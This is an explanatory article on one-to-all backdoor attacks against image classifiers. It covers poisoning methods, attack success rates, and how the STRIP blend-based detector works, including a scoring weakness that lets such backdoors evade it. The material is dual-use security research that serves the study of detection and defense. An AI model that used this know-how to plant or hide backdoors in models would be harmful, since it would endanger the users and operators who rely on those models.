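# One-to-all backdoor attacks on image classifiers and why they defeat blend-based input detection

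## Backdoors in image classifiers and how detectors are scored

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or 43 kinds of German traffic sign. A backdoor is a hidden behavior in such a network. The network labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture carries a particular mark, called the trigger, it gives a wrong label that an attacker chose in advance. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the first backdoors of this kind and illustrated the danger with a car whose sign reader mistakes a stickered stop sign for a speed limit sign.

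The network outputs one probability for each class, and these add up to 1. A digit reader shown a sloppy 3 might give 0.90 to the class 3 and 0.06 to the class 8, and spread the last 0.04 over the other eight digits. The label is the class with the highest probability. Two pictures can therefore both be labeled 3, one with probability 0.99 and the other with 0.40, and some detectors use that difference.

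### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

Training adjusts a network's weights, often millions of numbers, until its predictions on a large collection of labeled pictures come close to the labels. Training doesn't check whether the labels are true, and an attacker can exploit this. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed a detector that became a standard point of comparison. To test it, they first planted a backdoor themselves. They stamped a nine-pixel square in the bottom right corner of 600 of 50,000 training images of handwritten digits and changed all 600 labels to 7. The altered images have little in common except the square and the label, so the weights that fit them best link the square to 7. The network still learns to read digits normally from the remaining images, which keep their true labels. After training, the network classified 99.86% of the digits with the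 square as 7.

To explain how one network can hold both behaviors, Gu and colleagues describe a hypothetical pair of networks side by side. One classifies digits, the other only detects the trigger, and a final layer overrides the digit classifier whenever the trigger is detected. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the customer specifies the architecture, but poisoned training can encode the equivalent of both networks in the weights of one.

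The trigger can be a square, but *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), also lists faint noise, reflections, slight warping of the picture and physical objects such as a pair of glasses. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, by Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), explains that a clean network shown a picture with the trigger still gives the benign class, meaning the picture's true class, with high probability. This separates backdoors from adversarial examples, which are small disturbances that an attacker computes against a finished network without having tampered with its training.

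The attacker picks a trigger and a label rule, which sets the wrong label for each benign class. In an all-to-one attack, every picture with the trigger gets the same label, as with the 7 above. A one-to-all attack also uses a single trigger, but each benign class has its own wrong label, such as the next digit up. Li and colleagues call this attack all-to-all, and Fu and colleagues call it all-label.

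| Digit in the picture | Label without the trigger | Label with the trigger, all-to-one | Label with the trigger, one-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Li and colleagues found only a few studies of one-to-all attacks, although they considered these attacks the more serious kind because many defenses look for a single target label.

### Why clean accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

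A careful customer tests a new model on pictures held back from training and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. In the attack Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker's first goal is to pass this test, even without seeing the customer's pictures. This is easy because the held-back pictures carry no trigger, so they never set off the backdoor, and too little of the training data is poisoned to reduce accuracy much on clean pictures.

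Gao and colleagues found that backdoors barely changed their networks' accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the backdoored network classified 98.86% of clean images correctly, compared with 98.62% for a network trained on clean data. The corresponding figures were 87.23% and 88.27% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and 96.22% and 96.38% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. Even the largest gap, about one percentage point, would not reveal the backdoor to a customer who has no cleanly trained version of the model for comparison.

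Cruder forms of poisoning do show up in such a test. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that ordinary performance measures usually expose availability poisoning, which degrades a model's overall performance. A customer who suspects a backdoor could try stamping marks on clean pictures, but the trigger may have any shape, color, size or position, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to guess.

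### The defender's position

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a user can lose control over training: using third-party data, training on a third party's platform, or adopting a finished model. The defender has fewer options in each successive case. A user with a suspect data set can still clean it before training, but one who has downloaded a finished model can work only on the model itself and on images before they enter it.

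Most input detectors are designed for a defender in this last position, who receives a finished model. The defender has a small set of clean images but no example of the trigger, and must accept or reject each test image as it arrives. Fu and colleagues allow at most about 30 clean images. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 backdoor defenses, treat access to some clean held-out data as a standard assumption in the literature. Some settings are stricter. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the defender has no images and must judge the model from its responses to artificial inputs.

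Detectors also differ in how much access to the model they need. Fu and colleagues assume that the defender sees only the model's outputs, and Gao and colleagues' detector needs only the class probabilities. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the defender can change the model's weights, which is reasonable for a downloaded model but not for one that a company offers only as an online service.

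Input detection checks whether a particular test image carries a trigger. Hou and colleagues liken it to a firewall in front of a deployed model. Model inspection checks whether the network itself contains a backdoor and, if so, which label the backdoor leads to. It is normally done before anyone uses the network. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) counts an inspection as successful only if it is right about both the backdoor's presence and its label. If a backdoor is found, the owner can discard the model or try to repair it. For repair, NIST mentions pruning, which removes parts of the network, and further training on clean data.

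Inspection and repair often require training or fine-tuning, and Hou and colleagues argue that many users of third-party models lack the computing resources for it. An input detector avoids that computation and, as Fu and colleagues stress, lets the owner keep using a backdoored model. But it leaves the backdoor in place, so it has to examine every image for as long as the model is in use, and any poisoned input it misses still has its full effect.

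Both approaches also need some assumption about what a backdoor looks like. NIST cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without assumptions about the attack. An input detector relies on an assumption about how the model behaves when the trigger is present, and an attacker who violates it may evade detection.

### Scoring the attack and the detector

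Two measures describe the attack. Clean accuracy is the share of clean images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of poisoned inputs, meaning images with the trigger, that receive the attacker-chosen label. Under the one-to-all rule in the table, a 3 with the trigger counts as a success only if the model labels it 4, so a different wrong label, such as 8, does not count.

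Gao and colleagues score the detector with two error rates. The false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, and the false acceptance rate is the share of poisoned inputs that it lets through. Others, including Fu and colleagues, report a false positive rate, which is the same as the false rejection rate, and a true positive rate, which is 1 minus the false acceptance rate.

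Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each image and flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that one of them gives these scores to five clean and five poisoned images:

| Group | Suspicion scores |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 |
| Poisoned | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |

With the threshold at 0.55, the detector flags one clean image (0.70) and misses one poisoned image (0.40), so both error rates are 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false rejection rate to zero, but the detector then misses two of the five poisoned images. Lowering it to 0.38 catches every poisoned image but flags two clean ones.

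In practice, the defender can estimate only one side of this trade-off, the false rejection rate, because clean images are enough for that. Gao and colleagues therefore fix that rate first, at 1% for example, and derive the threshold from it. Measuring the false acceptance rate requires poisoned inputs, which the defender does not have, so only a researcher who has planted the backdoor can do it.

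AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of poisoned inputs caught against the share of clean inputs flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. The ten images above form 25 such pairs. The poisoned image with a score of 0.40 scores higher than three clean images, the one with 0.60 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. The poisoned image therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Perfect separation gives 1, and a detector that assigns scores at random gives about 0.5.

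An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate clean images as more suspicious than poisoned ones, which is different from guessing. If the two groups in the table exchange their scores, the poisoned image scores higher in only 3 of the 25 pairs, and the AUROC drops to 0.12. The scores still separate the groups well, but in the wrong direction. A defender who knew this could flag low scores instead of high ones and recover the AUROC of 0.88. But the defender has no poisoned images to learn this from, and a reversed detector would fail against an attack for which the original direction was right.

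AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A filter that rejects 40% of legitimate images is useless in most applications, but that part of the curve counts toward the area like any other. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the same measures to backdoors in text models, therefore reports the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate alongside the AUROC. AUROC doesn't reflect how rare attacks are either, because it compares clean and poisoned images regardless of how many there are of each. If 10 images in a stream of 10,000 are poisoned, a detector with a false rejection rate of 1% will flag about 100 clean images, ten times the number of poisoned ones.

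Comparing results across papers requires some care. Abad and colleagues found no standard set of measures among the defenses they reviewed. They also found that over 73% of the defenses had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, whereas only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes. MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain small images in ten classes, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well a defense works on larger images.

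### Prediction entropy

Several detectors derive their suspicion score from how certain the model is. Prediction entropy measures this in bits. If the model gives the classes the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over all classes and a class with probability zero contributes nothing. Take a classifier with four classes. If it outputs 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If it outputs 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.85 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits that four equal probabilities would give. Full certainty in one class gives zero. With ten classes the maximum is about 3.32 bits, so entropies from models with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable.

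Entropy does not depend on which class receives which probability. A prediction that puts 0.97 on "cat" has the same entropy as one that puts 0.97 on "truck" and splits the rest the same way, so a confident mistake can score as low as a confident correct answer. Averaging over several altered copies of an image does not change this. Gao and colleagues compute the entropy of the prediction for each copy, average the results, and treat a low average as the sign of a trigger. If the model were certain of a different class for every copy, the average would still be close to zero.

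## How one-to-all poisoning works and how well it succeeds

Number the K classes of a classifier from 0 to K − 1, and write η(y) for the label that the attacker wants on a picture of benign class y once it carries the trigger. This function η is the label rule. If T(x) is the picture x with the trigger added, the backdoored network f should satisfy two conditions:

f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = η(y)

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Impart*, set out the two usual choices of η. In an all-to-one attack, η(y) = c, with the same class c for every y. In a one-to-all attack the usual choice is

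η(y) = (y + 1) mod K

where "mod K" means the remainder after division by K. With ten digits, η(3) = 4 and η(9) = 10 mod 10 = 0, so the last class wraps around to the first.

This shift gives every class a new label, and no two classes get the same one. If a test set has the same number of pictures from each class, a fully successful attack produces every label equally often, just as the clean pictures do. Under a constant rule, all the triggered pictures get the label c, and someone who counted the model's outputs might notice.

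The shift rule limits the attacker's flexibility, because a 3 with the trigger can only become a 4. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an office building with face recognition on the doors. An intruder who wants to enter several managers' offices has to pass as several people, but a shift rule lets the intruder pass as only one other person.

### Names for the attack

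Gu and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017 as "all-to-all", meaning from all benign classes to all labels. Fu and colleagues also call it "one-to-all". The "one" in that name is best read as the single trigger, whereas the "one" in "all-to-one" is the single label.

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "All-to-X" for attacks in which the attacker sorts the benign classes into X groups and assigns each group its own label, with the same trigger throughout. X is the number of different values that η takes, so X = 1 is the all-to-one attack and X = K is the one-to-all attack. Intermediate values of X are useful for experiments because they show what happens as the label depends more finely on the benign class.

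### Two attacks that look similar

Some backdoors target several labels by using several triggers. Hou, Hua and colleagues describe the One-to-N attack, in which the attacker alters a small square in the bottom right corner of the image, and the strength of the change determines the label. Their own M-to-N attack provides M interchangeable triggers for each of N labels. Fu and colleagues tested a version on face photographs, with sunglasses, lipstick and eyebrows as three triggers for three labels. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) mentions variants in which different triggers lead to the same label.

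In all of these attacks, the attacker chooses the label by choosing the trigger, regardless of the image's true class. Wang and colleagues therefore view One-to-N as several all-to-one attacks in one network. They found that a defense built for all-to-one attacks worked better against One-to-N than against All-to-X attacks with the same number of labels.

The other attack that resembles one-to-all poisoning has one trigger and one label, but the trigger works only on certain benign classes. *Isolate Trigger* traces the idea to Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method of model inspection. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed that such a backdoor is easy to plant. Besides the usual poisoned images, they added "cover" images from other classes, which carry the trigger but keep their true labels. Training on the cover images penalizes a network for responding to the trigger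 alone. With 2.1% of the training data altered, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the chosen class and on only 12.1% of images from the others. A network with this backdoor has to use the benign class to determine whether the trigger applies, but it gives the same wrong label whenever the trigger does.

### What the network has to learn

When every triggered image gets the same label, the network can ignore everything in the picture except the trigger. Tang and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs by putting a trigger on 200 images from a single class, 0.5% of the training data, and changing their labels to one target. The trained network classified 54.6% of triggered images from across all classes as the target, although its training data had included no triggered images from most of those classes. When they used 200 images from each of ten classes, the figure was 95.8%.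 They also placed the trigger on random images that belonged to none of the classes, and the networks gave at least 98.7% of these the target label.

In a one-to-all backdoor, the network can't rely on the trigger alone. It has to recognize the image's benign class, detect the trigger, and give the label that the rule assigns to that class. A random image has no benign class to shift, so the rule doesn't define a correct answer for it. Wang and colleagues say that in All-to-X attacks in general, the network must first recognize the original class of a poisoned input, much as it does for a clean one.

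The network also learns less from each poisoned example than it would in an all-to-one attack, because the class numbering is arbitrary to it. On CIFAR-10, where class 3 is cat, 4 is deer, 9 is truck and 0 is airplane, the shift rule turns cats into deer and trucks into airplanes. Poisoned pictures of cats provide no information that a truck should become an airplane. The attacker therefore needs examples from every class, whereas Tang and colleagues got more than halfway to a working all-to-one backdoor with examples from only one class.

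For this attack, Gu and colleagues extend their picture of networks side by side. The imagined machine now has two copies of the same digit classifier running in parallel, and the second copy has its output labels permuted, so that whatever it reads as a 3 it reports as a 4. A third network looks for the trigger and passes on the second copy's answer if the trigger is present and the first copy's answer if not. In symbols, with f(x) now standing for the full list of class probabilities,

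f*(x) = (1 − d(x)) · f(x) + d(x) · P f(x)

where d(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and P moves each probability to the next class. For a sloppy 3 to which the classifier gives 0.90 for the class 3 and 0.06 for the class 8, the machine outputs 0.90 for 4 and 0.06 for 9 once the trigger is added.

The two copies perform the same classification, so a single classifier followed by an optional label shift would work equally well. The backdoor adds a trigger detector and a relabeling step. If the classifier mistakes a 3 for an 8, the trigger changes the answer to 9 instead of 4, and the attack fails on that image. The attack success rate of a network that worked this way could therefore hardly exceed its accuracy on clean images.

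### The MNIST experiment

Gu and colleagues tested whether a standard digit classifier, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, could learn the same behavior through its weights alone. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor. They picked training images at random, put the trigger on copies of them, and added the copies to the training set, each labeled with the next digit up.

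The error rates below are percentages, and the digits are ordered by how often the backdoored network misclassifies clean images of them. For triggered images, an error is any output other than the next digit.

| Digit | Backdoored network, clean images | Backdoored network, triggered images | Clean network, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
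| 7 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images, and the backdoored network did slightly better on clean digits than the network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also trained 90 networks with a simpler backdoor that changes one digit to another, one network for each possible pair. The worst of these had an error of 0.09% on triggered images. The one-to-all backdoor is therefore measurably harder to learn even on MNIST, although the difference is too small to matter to an attacker.

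The errors on triggered images roughly follow the errors on clean ones. The digit 9 has the highest error rate in every column, and for 6 and 9 the backdoored network has the same error rate with and without the trigger. This is what one would expect if the network first classifies the digit and then shifts the label. But the evidence is weak, because MNIST has only about 1,000 test images per digit, so a tenth of a percentage point is about one image. The digit 2 also doesn't fit the pattern well, with about five more errors when the trigger is present.

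Gu and colleagues also examined the filters in the one-to-all networks. The classifier's first layer has 16 small filters, each of which responds to a particular local pattern of light and dark. For both triggers, some filters appeared to be dedicated to detecting the trigger. This supports the separate trigger detector in the three-network picture, but it doesn't show how the relabeling happens. Gu and colleagues also identified these filters by eye, not by removing them to see whether the backdoor stopped working.

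They found no such filters in a later experiment with US traffic signs, where the trigger appears at different sizes and angles. The signal appeared deeper in the network, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer. This backdoor assigned a random wrong label, so the result applies to one-to-all attacks only by analogy. It does show that a network can detect the trigger while still representing the sign, as a one-to-all backdoor must.

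As the share of triggered images in the training data grew, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose. A share of 10% was enough for the attack to succeed. Fu and colleagues later repeated the attack on MNIST with the trigger on 15% of the images in each class. Their network reached an attack success rate of 95.17% and a clean accuracy of 97.24%, both lower than in the original experiment. The success rate was still within the range of 92.21% to 100% for five all-to-one backdoors that they planted on MNIST with other triggers.

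### How success falls with more labels and less poison

MNIST is too easy to show the effect of the harder task. Wang and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, using a white square of three by three pixels as the trigger. They varied the number of attacker-chosen labels and the poisoning rate, which is the share of training images the attacker alters. The conference version of the paper (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for the higher poisoning rate.

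| Number of attacker-chosen labels | Attack success, 0.2% poisoned | Attack success, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all-to-one) | 87.8% | 97.4% |
| 2 | below 72% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 50.7% | 87.6% |
| 10 (one-to-all) | 43.8% | 86.7% |

At the 5% rate, most of the loss comes from going from one label to two, which accounts for about eight percentage points. Going from two labels to ten adds only another 2.5 points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs. The main difficulty seems to be that the network must use the benign class at all, and distinguishing more classes adds little.

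The number of target labels matters much more when few images are poisoned. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a poisoning rate of 0.2% means 100 poisoned images. In an all-to-one attack, all 100 link the trigger to the same label. In a one-to-all attack, they are split among ten different associations, with about ten images for each. At a rate of 5%, there are about 250 images per class, which is apparently enough for the model to learn most of the rule.

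The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of labels, because Wang and colleagues used the shift rule for ten labels but random assignments for two and five. The choice of rule also affects the attack success rate. By choosing the rule more carefully, they raised that rate by an average of 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 16.4 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of similar small photographs, and 14.1 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

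Wang and colleagues' training curves suggest the same difficulty. In the first rounds of training, the network's error on poisoned images dropped rapidly only when there was a single attacker-chosen label. With ten labels, the error was higher on poisoned images than on clean ones. An all-to-one backdoor is easier to learn than the classification task itself, but a one-to-all backdoor includes that task. They also found that patterns spread over the whole image were less effective triggers than small patches, which they attribute to the patterns obscuring the features the network needs to identify the benign class.

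Wang and colleagues think designers of defenses have paid little attention to attacks with several labels because their success rates are low. They may be right, but the 43.8% applies to an attacker who can alter only one training image in 500. An attacker who supplies the finished model controls the whole training set and doesn't have this limit.

### Success and clean accuracy

Earlier work had recorded high success rates under that more generous assumption. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) jointly trained a network that computes a different trigger for each picture and a classifier that responds to those triggers. A trigger made for one picture usually does nothing on another. Nguyen and Tran tested this attack with a constant label rule and with the shift rule.

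| Data set | Clean accuracy of the one-to-all network | Attack success, one-to-all | Attack success, all-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.46% | 98.47% | 99.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.49% | 93.16% | 99.32% |
| GTSRB | 98.93% | 98.13% | 99.84% |

On each data set, the one-to-all attack's success rate is 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points below the network's clean accuracy. Clean accuracy does not limit the all-to-one attack, whose success rate on CIFAR-10 is well above it. Both results match what the three-network picture predicts.

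The same paper reports a more direct test, though its purpose was to check whether simple image processing would disable the backdoor. The CIFAR-10 pictures were smoothed, which blurs the objects in them. With moderate smoothing, the one-to-all network's accuracy on clean pictures fell to 68.37% and its attack success rate to 66.63%. With stronger smoothing, the two figures were 34.76% and 35.29%. The all-to-one network's clean accuracy also fell, to 69.30% and then 35.24%, but its attack success rate stayed above 99.6%. The smoothing evidently left the triggers working but impaired the network's ability to recognize the objects, and the one-to-all attack became less successful as a result.

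This is much better evidence than the per-digit errors on MNIST, because the two rates move together over a range of 60 percentage points. Nguyen and Tran report only averages, so the attack may have failed on different pictures from those the network misread when clean. Their triggers also vary from picture to picture, so the attack is an unusual example of the one-to-all type.

Zhao and colleagues found the same relation for other triggers on harder data sets. WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture, achieved 99.56% success on CIFAR-100 with a single target label. Under the shift rule it achieved 74.05%, close to the clean accuracy of 74.50%. For LIRA, which assumes an attacker with full access to the model, success on Tiny ImageNet fell from 100% to 59%, where clean accuracy was 58%. A one-to-all attack therefore succeeds less often on a less accurate classifier. Clean accuracy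 is roughly an upper limit on success, and an attack can fall short of it when too few images are poisoned. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, a clean network classified 91.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the attack's success rate was 86.7% at 5% poisoning and 43.8% at 0.2%.

One attack exceeds the ceiling. Zhao and colleagues designed Impart for the shift rule, and on CIFAR-100 its best version succeeded on 92.94% of triggered pictures, although the network classified only 75.62% of clean ones correctly. Impart replaces the single, label-independent trigger with a faint disturbance computed for each picture. The attacker, who knows the picture's benign class, applies the shift rule to get the target label, then computes a disturbance that resembles a separately trained network's representation of that label. Because the disturbance contains information about the target label, the victim's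 network no longer has to work out the benign class.

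## How blend-based detection works

An all-to-one trigger is useful to an attacker because it works on any picture. Gao and colleagues saw that this also makes it detectable. If the trigger alone determines the label, the label should stay the same even when the rest of the picture changes drastically. A clean picture's label depends on its content, so the label should change when the content does. Their detector, STRIP (short for "strong intentional perturbation"), alters the picture under test by laying other pictures over it. They presented it at a computer security conference in December 2019.

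One demonstration used a handwritten 8 and the backdoored digit reader, whose trigger is a small square and whose attacker-chosen label is 7. The network gave different labels to blends of the clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. When the square was added to the 8, the network labeled all four blends as 7. Three other test digits were then each blended with 1,000 randomly drawn digits. The labels again varied for the clean versions and stayed at 7 for the versions with the square.

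### The procedure

STRIP runs alongside the deployed model and checks every input image x. The defender needs a set of clean images, a number of blends N and a threshold t.

1. Make N copies of x and draw N clean images c₁, ..., c_N at random.
2. Blend each copy with one clean image, pixel by pixel: bₙ = α·x + β·cₙ.
3. Run the model on every blend. For blend n it returns the probabilities pₙ₁, pₙ₂ and so on, one for each class.
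4. Compute the entropy of each prediction: Hₙ = −Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ.
5. Average over the blends: H = (H₁ + H₂ + ... + H_N) / N.
6. Flag x as poisoned if H ≤ t.

The model also classifies x itself in the usual way, and the application uses that label only if STRIP raises no alarm.

Suppose a classifier has four classes and N is 4. For a clean picture, the four predictions might be (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Their entropies are about 1.85, 1.00, 1.36 and 0.24 bits, so H is 1.11. For a picture with a trigger, the model might put 0.97 on the attacker-chosen label in all four blends, and H would be 0.24. Any threshold between 0.24 and 1.11 separates the two. A single blend would not be enough, because the last blend of the clean picture has the same entropy as the blends of the picture with the trigger.

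Gao and colleagues blend images with addWeighted, a function from the image library OpenCV that takes the weights from the caller, but they don't state the weights α and β they used. Two teams that implement STRIP from the paper could therefore test quite different perturbations. For example, two overlapping pixels might have brightness 200 and 80 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If both weights are 0.5, the blended pixel has brightness 140, and both pictures lose half their contrast. If both weights are 1, the sum is 280, which the function cuts to 255. A white trigger square then stays fully white whatever lies over it, whereas with weights of 0.5 it turns gray wherever the other picture is dark.

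STRIP doesn't need labels for the clean images. Gao and colleagues contrast it with SentiNet, a detector from the same period that cuts a suspicious region out of the test image, pastes it onto clean images and counts how many of them the model then misclassifies. SentiNet needs the true labels to count these errors, and it works poorly when the trigger covers much of the picture. STRIP blends the whole picture, so it doesn't have to locate the trigger or assume it is small.

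Blending is only one possible perturbation. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing some words at random, since most replacements will miss the trigger. STRIP-ViTA, a follow-up by Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), applies the same principle to text and audio as well as images.

### Setting the threshold from clean images

Gao and colleagues derive t from clean pictures alone. The defender runs the first five steps on a number of clean test pictures, which gives one value of H for each, and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ. The defender then decides what share of clean pictures STRIP may reject by mistake and assumes that the values of H follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In a normal distribution, 1% of the values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a false rejection rate of 1% corresponds to

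t = μ − 2.33σ

On CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, Gao and colleagues measured a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. The formula gives 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27, and they report 0.28, a difference that rounding can explain. For a false rejection rate of 2% the multiplier drops to 2.05 and their threshold rises to 0.36. For 0.5% the multiplier is 2.58 and the threshold is 0.20.

Assuming a normal distribution lets the defender use far fewer clean pictures. With 100 of them, an estimate of the lowest 1% taken directly from the values would depend on a single picture, but the mean and standard deviation use all 100. The assumption seems sound on CIFAR-10. The lowest value among the 2,000 clean pictures was 0.029, about 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, and a normal distribution would put one or two values out of 2,000 at least that far down.

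The normal distribution fits less well on MNIST, where the mean entropy is only 0.196 bits and the standard deviation is 0.074. Gao and colleagues obtained a negative threshold for a false rejection rate of 0.05%. Entropy is never negative, so the detector would accept every picture. The low mean also leaves little room between the entropies of clean and poisoned pictures, and it shows that a threshold from one model is useless for another.

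Some implementations set the threshold differently. BackdoorBench, a public library of backdoor attacks and defenses, includes a version of STRIP that uses the smallest and largest entropy among the clean samples as thresholds, according to the documentation of *detection_infer.strip*. The defender no longer needs a normal distribution, but also no longer chooses the false rejection rate. If n clean pictures set the limits, a further clean picture from the same source has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside them, which is about 2% for 100 pictures and 0.1% for 2,000. The upper limit also departs from the original idea, in which high entropy is a sign that the picture is clean.

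The number of blends can also be set without poisoned pictures. The value of H for a given picture depends partly on which clean images happen to be drawn, and this random part shrinks as N grows. Write σ_x² for the variance between pictures that would remain after infinitely many blends, and σ_b² for the typical variance between blends of the same picture. Then the variance of H over clean pictures is

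σ² = σ_x² + σ_b² / N

Gao and colleagues recommend raising the number of blends, N, until the standard deviation levels off. On their traffic sign network, this happened at around ten blends.

### The results of 2019

Gao and colleagues used 100 blends per picture in the main experiments and tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 poisoned pictures for each trigger. All the backdoors were all-to-one. The table gives the results at a false rejection rate of 1%.

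| Data set and trigger | Mean entropy of clean pictures | Standard deviation | Threshold | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine-pixel square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart as large as the image | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% |

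On the two harder data sets, the entropies of poisoned and clean pictures did not overlap. With the small trigger on CIFAR-10, the highest entropy of any poisoned picture was below 0.00000001 bits, while the lowest of any clean picture was 0.029. With the large trigger, these figures were 0.005 and 0.092. Zero misses among 2,000 pictures is a strong result for such a simple method, though the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.15%.

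STRIP's weakest result was with the square trigger on MNIST, the easiest data set. It missed 37 of the 2,000 poisoned digits (1.85%) at a false rejection rate of 1%, and 15 at a rate of 3%. The paper's summary figure of less than 1% is true of the average over the four triggers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is 0.46%. But Gao and colleagues also state that a false rejection rate of 1% always kept the false acceptance rate below 1%, which their result for the square contradicts.

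Gao and colleagues add that most of the poisoned inputs the detector missed were harmless because they had lost their effect. This is hard to reconcile with the MNIST figures. The square changed the label of 99.86% of digits, so only about three in 2,000 were harmless, far fewer than the 37 misses. The remark makes more sense if the trigger still worked on the missed digits but stopped working once they were blended, which would make the misses real attacks.

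STRIP's running time was moderate. On GTSRB, with a 20-layer network and ten blends, it took 6.125 milliseconds per picture, of which blending took only 0.1. Classifying one picture without STRIP took 4.63 milliseconds. Ten predictions take only a little longer than one because a graphics processor can handle them as a batch. Running STRIP after the normal prediction would slightly more than double the total time, and running the two in parallel would avoid much of the delay.

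Later tests by other groups gave less favorable results, even for single-label backdoors. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), which proposes a competing detector, reports that STRIP caught 96.32% of inputs poisoned with faint triggers on CIFAR-10, but only 73.95% on GTSRB and 63.40% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. The 2019 figures are best read as STRIP's performance against conspicuous triggers with one target label.

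When STRIP raises an alarm, the label that keeps recurring across the blends is probably the attacker's target. Gao and colleagues point out that knowing this label would speed up Neural Cleanse, a model inspection method that otherwise has to search for a possible trigger for each class in turn. They also suggest buying models from several providers and running STRIP on each. Different attackers would probably choose different triggers, so a picture that sets off the backdoor in one model would not affect the others, and a majority vote would still give the right label.

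### Two ways to compute the entropy

STRIP averages the entropies of the model's predictions on the separate blends. This average measures how uncertain the model's prediction is on a typical blend, not whether the predicted class differs between blends, although Gao and colleagues describe STRIP as a measure of how random the predicted classes are across the blends.

The alternative is to average the predictions first and take the entropy afterwards. With H(p) for the entropy of a list of probabilities p, the two scores are

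average of the entropies = [H(p₁) + ... + H(p_N)] / N

entropy of the average = H([p₁ + ... + p_N] / N)

The second score is never smaller than the first, and the two are equal only if the model makes the same prediction for every blend. The difference measures how much the predictions disagree. The table shows some extreme cases, in bits, for ten blends and ten classes.

| Predictions on the ten blends | Average of the entropies | Entropy of the average |
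|---|---|---|
| All certain of the same class | 0 | 0 |
| Five certain of one class, five of another | 0 | 1 |
| Each certain of a different class | 0 | 3.32 |
| Each spread evenly over all classes | 3.32 | 3.32 |

In the third row, the ten labels look completely random, and the second score is at its maximum. But Gao and colleagues' published formula gives the same input the lowest possible entropy, so STRIP flags it as poisoned.

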